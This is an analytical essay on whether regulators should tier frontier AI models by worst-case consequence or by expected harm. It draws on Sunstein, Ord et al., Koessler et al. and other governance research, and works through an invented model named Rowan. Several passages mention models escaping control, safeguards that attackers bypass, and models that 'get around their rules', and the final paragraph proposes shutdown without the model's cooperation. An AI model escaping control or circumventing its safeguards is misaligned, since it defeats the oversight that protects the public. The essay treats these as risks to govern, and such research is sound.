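The assessors in the Rowan example had to judge whether each scenario was realistic, but not estimate its yearly probability. A regulator who sorts frontier models this way has to defend leaving probability out. People ultimately want to reduce expected harm, which depends on both probability and consequence, so a ranking based on consequence alone will sometimes be wrong. The usual defence is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably enough to use them.

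### No failure record

No frontier model has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the probability of one from past frequency. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can only list the outcomes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks AI may be a case of uncertainty. He asks whether the chance that AI will produce "horrific harm" within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and sees no basis for an answer. People can still compare worst cases without knowing the odds. Under the "maximin" rule, they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

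*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI is not special in this respect, since the engineers who warned against launching the Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Experts often have to build rough probabilities from qualitative judgements, and anyone who faces an unavoidable choice needs them. The argument is right about the decision to release a model, because anyone who approves a release must think the danger is small enough. It is less convincing about the decision to inspect a developer, because the inspection would supply some of the evidence needed to estimate the danger.

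A different objection is that the size of the harm may be as unknowable as its probability. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties in which neither can be calculated. A consequence tier is still easier to assign than one based on expected harm, because an assessor only needs to place a scenario in a broad band, and the top band needs no upper limit. Fry's argument holds for harms nobody has thought of, which no list of scenarios will contain.

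Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, also assumes that the probabilities are unknown but reaches the opposite conclusion about oversight. Howell reasons that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know in advance, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for particular uses, with redress and insurance for people who get hurt. This approach could work well for a wrongly refused loan or a botched software update, where the victim can make a claim and the company can pay it, but it would work badly for a pandemic, which could cost far more than any AI company owns.

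The lack of data is also a matter of degree. Criminals already use AI, so analysts have some evidence about cyberattacks, but nobody has a record of models escaping control. Sunstein calls the cases in between "bounded uncertainty", such as when experts can say only that a probability is between 1 and 5 percent. He suggests a break-even test for these cases. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having even at the lowest estimate.

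Oversight of frontier AI does not pass that test so easily, because its benefit may be zero if no disaster was coming. A regulator can turn the calculation round, though. Suppose outside testing of a model costs $50 million a year, and the disaster it might help prevent would cost $100 billion:

break-even reduction in the yearly chance = $50 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

The testing is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than 1 in 2,000. Judging whether it does so still involves probability, but it is easier than estimating the chance itself, and people who disagree widely about that chance may agree that the testing is worthwhile.

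### The developer supplies the estimate

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, and it gains from a low estimate of the probability of failure if that estimate decides the model's tier. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies can exploit the uncertainty in the process to get the results they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility", even though they support probability estimates. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be especially severe for the most advanced systems, which also present the most risk.

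Koessler and her co-authors suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to divide the work among several assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with ideas, another how much it helps to obtain the materials, and others the remaining three steps up to the weapon's release. No single assessor would then control the result. But this helps only if the assessors do not all err in the same direction, because their errors multiply, as they do in a dam's event tree.

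Developers can skew estimates of consequence too, as the choice of baseline for Rowan showed. But a regulator can set one baseline for everyone and check many of the facts behind a consequence estimate, such as how many hospitals use a model or whether it can complete a given task. If a developer claims that a disaster has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year, nobody can test the claim by waiting to see whether one happens. The conflict of interest is therefore a good reason to keep the developer's probability estimate out of the tiering decision.

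### What a very small probability is worth

Suppose a safety report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The argument may rest on a wrong theory, a model that leaves something out or a slip in the arithmetic. The full chance has two parts:

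P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report. P(X | not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is:

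(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001, or about 1 in a million

The result is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second part. With the same two assumptions, other claims give these results:

| Chance claimed in the report | Chance after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 |
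| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | About 1 in a million |

Correcting for the chance that the reasoning is mistaken hardly affects large probabilities, but it sets a floor under small ones, and claiming a probability below that floor doesn't lower the estimate further. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, at a conference on global catastrophic risks, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. If there is any realistic chance of a mistake in the reasoning, we can learn almost nothing about the danger from such a figure.

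The chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this estimate as a lower limit because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though they have strong reasons to be careful.

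"Probing the Improbable" mainly examines the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, but it also considers an earlier particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Some people feared that the earlier collider could create "strange matter", which would convert the whole Earth into strange matter too. A safety analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion for each year of operation, partly because similar collisions happen naturally in space and have not destroyed the Moon or stars. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far above the estimated chance of disaster.

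The analysis had a gap that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because only people on a surviving planet can look for evidence. They corrected for this and put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, which is lower than the original limit. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it.

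Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in the report is more likely to mean that the danger is larger than reported than smaller, because when a claimed probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that their method was wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate would be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported chance.

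For AI, the formula matters mostly when a developer argues that its safeguards make a disaster extremely unlikely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster in general are far from tiny, and for someone who already believes the chance is 5 percent, the correction makes little difference. But suppose a developer claims that the chance of a model escaping its control is 1 in a million a year. Outside reviewers think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of an escape if it is:

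(0.000001 × 0.95) + (0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000 a year

The developer could not lower the yearly chance much by refining its estimate. A second, independent argument would help far more. If that argument also had a 1 in 20 chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only 1 time in 400, and the yearly chance would fall to about 1 in 40,000. This supports requiring outside review of any model whose escape could be catastrophic, however small the developer's estimate. It doesn't support ignoring probability, since the formula produces one. The benefit also shrinks if the arguments share a mistake, as at Oroville Dam, where the reviewers all held the same mistaken belief about the rock.

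### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002), an earlier essay, the same scholar describes what can go wrong when people concentrate on the worst case. Strong emotions lead them to focus on how bad an outcome would be and to pay too little attention to how likely it is. Sunstein cites an experiment in which psychologists asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a short, painful electric shock. The median answers were:

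| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one. They paid less than one and a half times as much to avoid a near-certain shock as to avoid an unlikely one. Sunstein then asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, the average payment rose by 173 percent if the question described the cancer plainly, but by only 81 percent if it described the disease as gruesome and painful. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the first.

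Sunstein worries that governments make the same mistake, setting strict rules for remote dangers that frighten people and weak rules for likely dangers that do not. A consequence tier looks like a deliberate version of this, because it puts a danger with a 1 percent chance of happening in the same class as an equally severe one with a 99 percent chance. If the tier alone decided where the safety budget went, this criticism would be decisive. Much the same problem led dam owners to add probability back.

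But the people in the experiment knew the odds and largely disregarded them, while a regulator of frontier AI often doesn't know the odds. Sunstein accepts in a footnote that people who cannot assign probabilities "might do well to focus on the worst case". The objection is therefore stronger for dangers with some evidence, such as ransomware, than for those with none, such as an escape.

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a small probability as zero. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90 percent said they would not wear a seatbelt. A developer could make its model's risk seem just as negligible by reporting that the model gives dangerous advice only once in 4 million conversations, which is the same probability. With a billion conversations a day, that would be 250 dangerous answers daily. Consequence tiers offer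 some protection against this mistake because they depend on the total harm rather than the chance of harm in a single use.

### A worst case for almost anything

A determined critic can describe a disaster that starts with any technology. *The Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, makes this complaint about the precautionary principle, which says regulators should act against serious dangers without waiting for proof. It argues that the principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. With frontier AI, releasing a powerful model might help somebody attack a hospital, but withholding it might deprive the hospital of software that could have stopped an attack.

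Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. Ord and colleagues consider whether their own argument would forbid dropping a pencil. They answer that a falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so dropping it and not dropping it are equally likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

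The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, uses a similar filter. Gardiner thinks people should guard against the worst case only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they would give up, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. The threats must also be "realistic". Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability.

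A regulator cannot sort systems strictly by consequence alone, because it also has to judge which failures are realistic, as a dam engineer does when assuming a breach. But it can avoid estimating the probability numerically, which helps when assessors disagree. If one assessor puts the yearly chance of a model being stolen at 1 in 50 and another puts it at 1 in 5,000, both would probably still accept that theft is realistic. In a ranking by expected harm, that hundredfold difference could move the model by several places.

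A company that wanted a lower tier could use the filter to dismiss every serious scenario as far-fetched. A regulator could limit this by asking for specific evidence on points such as whether the model has the necessary ability, whether anyone would want to use it that way, and whether something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. If the evidence were mixed, the scenario would stay on the list until the developer showed why it should be removed.

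How much it matters that a tier ignores probability depends on what the tier requires. Sunstein suggests asking how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. He imagines a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, which would be foolish if nobody much minds losing $10 million. Outside testing preserves nearly all of a model's benefits, so a realistic worst case is reason enough for a regulator to require it. A ban gives up all the benefits, so it needs a stronger justification, usually including some idea of how likely the worst case is.

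### Safer systems in the same tier

If tiers depend only on consequence, a system whose developer spends heavily on monitoring and refusals gets the same tier as one whose developer spends nothing on them. Caputo and colleagues would let safeguards move a system to a lower tier. In one version of their proposal, a company could choose any combination of safeguards that reduced the risk enough. They expect this to encourage cheaper and better safeguards, because a company that invented one could release its models more easily.

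Caputo and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this advantage. They observe that attackers can currently remove or get around AI systems' safeguards, and conclude that extremely capable systems might belong in the "unacceptable" tier whatever safeguards they had. Safeguards could therefore make no difference to how their scheme classifies the most dangerous models, just as they make no difference when systems are tiered by consequence alone.

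A regulator can also reward safety without changing the tier. A developer whose safeguards held up in an outside attack test could face fewer inspections or get a quicker decision on its next release. It would lose those advantages if the safeguards later failed, but testing would have remained mandatory throughout. Reducing the possible harm itself, however, can justify a lower tier. A model that cannot design a virus would have a less severe biological scenario even with every safeguard switched off, so its tier should be lower if no other scenario is as bad.

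A related complaint is that every frontier model may land in the top tier. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that companies may set their thresholds too strictly if they ignore likelihood, because criminals may lack access to a model or society may have improved its defences. The possible theft of its weights was enough to put Rowan in the top tier, and most capable models have weights that somebody could steal.

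A crowded top tier is less of a problem for AI than for dams. The United States has thousands of high hazard dams, but only a small number of companies train frontier models, and a well-funded regulator could examine all of them. A tier that contains every frontier model still separates them from thousands of ordinary systems. However, inspectors could not use it to decide which frontier developer to visit first, and requiring approval before release for the whole tier could delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. Dividing the tier by severity would help only a little, since several models might share the same catastrophic scenario.

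### Tiers by expected harm

The main alternative is to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, and base the tier on the two combined. Caputo and colleagues give an example in a 2025 memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which they wrote following a meeting of experts. Regulators might accept an 85 percent chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95 percent chance, and a 1 percent chance of a serious harm but not a 5 percent chance. The tiers would show the public how much risk it was accepting, and developers could see how much each safeguard reduced that risk.

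Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose "risk thresholds", limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. One threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. The same limit could apply to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds might accidentally allow much more danger in one field than in the other. A company that had set its limit in advance would also find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever its model did was acceptable.

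These are good reasons to prefer expected harm when the estimates are reliable, but both papers concede that estimates for frontier AI often aren't. Koessler and her co-authors call AI risk estimates "highly unreliable" and recommend using them to inform decisions but not to determine them. Under their proposal, developers would use the estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. It is also difficult to choose how much risk to accept. They report that for accidents that kill 1,000 people, other industries and countries accept yearly chances ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

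Caputo and colleagues would use numerical estimates only where the possible error is tolerable. They think cybersecurity is promising for this, because small attacks on weak systems should come before large attacks on strong ones and provide data for the estimates. Where the possible error is too large, assessors would use tiers based on scenarios, and where those don't work, tiers based on capabilities. In the scenario version, the top tier would represent the full disaster, and partial signs of harm would put a system in a lower tier. This suits harms that build up gradually but could be too slow for an escaped model, which might give few such signs.

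They also want "safety buffers", so that an estimate near a boundary does not put a dangerous system in too low a tier. The buffer would be larger where measurements are less reliable. Suppose the lower tier allows expected harm of up to $1 billion a year:

| How far the estimate could be too low | Highest estimate allowed in the lower tier |
|---|---|
| 2 times | $500 million |
| 10 times | $100 million |
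| 1,000 times | $1 million |

If a model's worst scenario would cost $20 billion, an expected harm of $1 million a year implies an annual chance of 1 in 20,000. A developer whose estimates might be wrong by a factor of a thousand could hardly prove the chance was that low, so the model would stay in the higher tier mainly because of the damage it could do. The more uncertain the probability, the more closely a cautious expected-harm tier resembles a consequence tier. The two approaches differ most for dangers that experts can measure fairly well, where the case for using expected harm is stronger.

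### Oversight by consequence, duties by probability

The two approaches can be combined if consequence decides who is overseen and probability guides what those developers must do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's recommendations come close to this. They would use training compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger for stronger safeguards, and risk estimates as one consideration among several. A combined scheme could divide the decisions like this:

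| Decision | Main basis | Role of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to examine at all | Training compute | None |
| Which developers must accept outside testing and incident reporting | Harm in the worst realistic scenario, ignoring safeguards | Excludes far-fetched scenarios |
| Which weakness to fix first, and how often to inspect | Reduction in expected harm | Central |
| Whether to release a model | Benefits, capabilities and the danger that remains | One consideration among several |

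The invented model Rowan shows why the third decision needs probabilities. Suppose that better security would cost $40 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion theft disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. Testing each update before hospitals receive it would cost $5 million a year and cut the chance of a dosing error that kills 200 people from 10 percent to 2 percent. The severity scale used for Rowan equates one death with $10 million:

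- Better security: 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million of harm prevented a year, or $5 for every dollar spent.
- Testing updates: 0.08 × 200 × $10 million = $160 million a year, or $32 for every dollar spent.

The developer should start with the updates, even though theft determined the tier. Even if better security prevented five times as much harm as estimated, it would return $25 per dollar, still less than the updates. Security would come first only if it prevented more than about 6.4 times as much harm as estimated. A regulator who doubted the estimates that much could require both, since the second fix is cheap.

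The scheme would fail if a developer could avoid oversight by estimating a low probability of failure. It would have the same reason to understate the probability as before, and nobody outside the company would be checking. A verified estimate could reduce the number of inspections or change their focus, but not end them. The tier could also determine how strong the developer's evidence has to be, because a worse failure must be rarer.

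It is hardest to say whether approval before release should depend on consequence alone. Approval is a form of oversight, which is a reason to base it on consequence, but a refusal could deprive the public of as much as a ban would. It seems better for the tier to determine whether a release needs approval, and for evidence about likelihood to influence whether the developer gets it. If there is no credible estimate of a danger's likelihood, the regulator would have to fall back on Sunstein's comparison of the worst case with what people would lose by avoiding it. Reasonable regulators could still disagree about a model that might escape control, because the possible losses have no clear limit.

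### Fixed guarantees in other industries

A review by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, offers some support for using both kinds of evidence. It covers five fields and finds that each combines fixed, or "deterministic", requirements with estimates of probability:

| Field | Fixed requirement or method | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
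| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand set accidents, such as a major pipe break | Estimates for thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | Grids of likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Scores based mainly on the severity of a known weakness | Simulations of yearly financial loss |
| Finance | Banks must pass tests that assume a severe recession or market fall | Estimates of how likely losses of various sizes are |
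| US Navy submarines | Engineers must prove by tests and records that the hull meets its requirements | Selective use for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

A fixed requirement applies however unlikely the accident is. For example, an aircraft must be able to climb after an engine fails during takeoff, even if engines almost never fail then. The drawback is that engineers prepare only for the accidents on the list. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant involved a chain of equipment failures and human errors that the traditional analysis had struggled to predict. Probability studies were better suited to this kind of accident because they cover far more combinations of failures and errors.

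SUBSAFE, the submarine programme, goes furthest in leaving out probability. It aims to keep hulls watertight and ensure that a submarine can recover from flooding. Probability estimates cannot count towards certification, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead supply evidence that others can check, such as measurements of hull strength and records of where each material came from. This is a precedent for rejecting a developer's unverifiable estimate, but it works because the Navy has checkable evidence to use instead.

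Touzet and colleagues argue that AI governance should also mix the two, and that for some harms the probability "must be zero". No industry in their review achieves zero, and as Ord and colleagues would point out, a safety proof can contain a mistake. Touzet and colleagues also accept that AI developers cannot yet give comparable guarantees. Engineers cannot test a model's parts separately, as they can a reactor's. Nobody can list every accident a general-purpose model might cause, or directly test for a catastrophe such as loss of control. Models also sometimes get around their rules. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

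The review is better evidence for pairing two kinds of test than for consequence tiers. A tier determines which systems must be tested, while a fixed requirement is a standard they must pass. Until developers can prove properties of the models themselves, a regulator could set fixed requirements for the equipment and permissions around them, such as proof that staff can shut a model down without its cooperation, or that a sandboxed model has no physical connection to the internet. An inspector can check both without knowing how likely the model is to misbehave.
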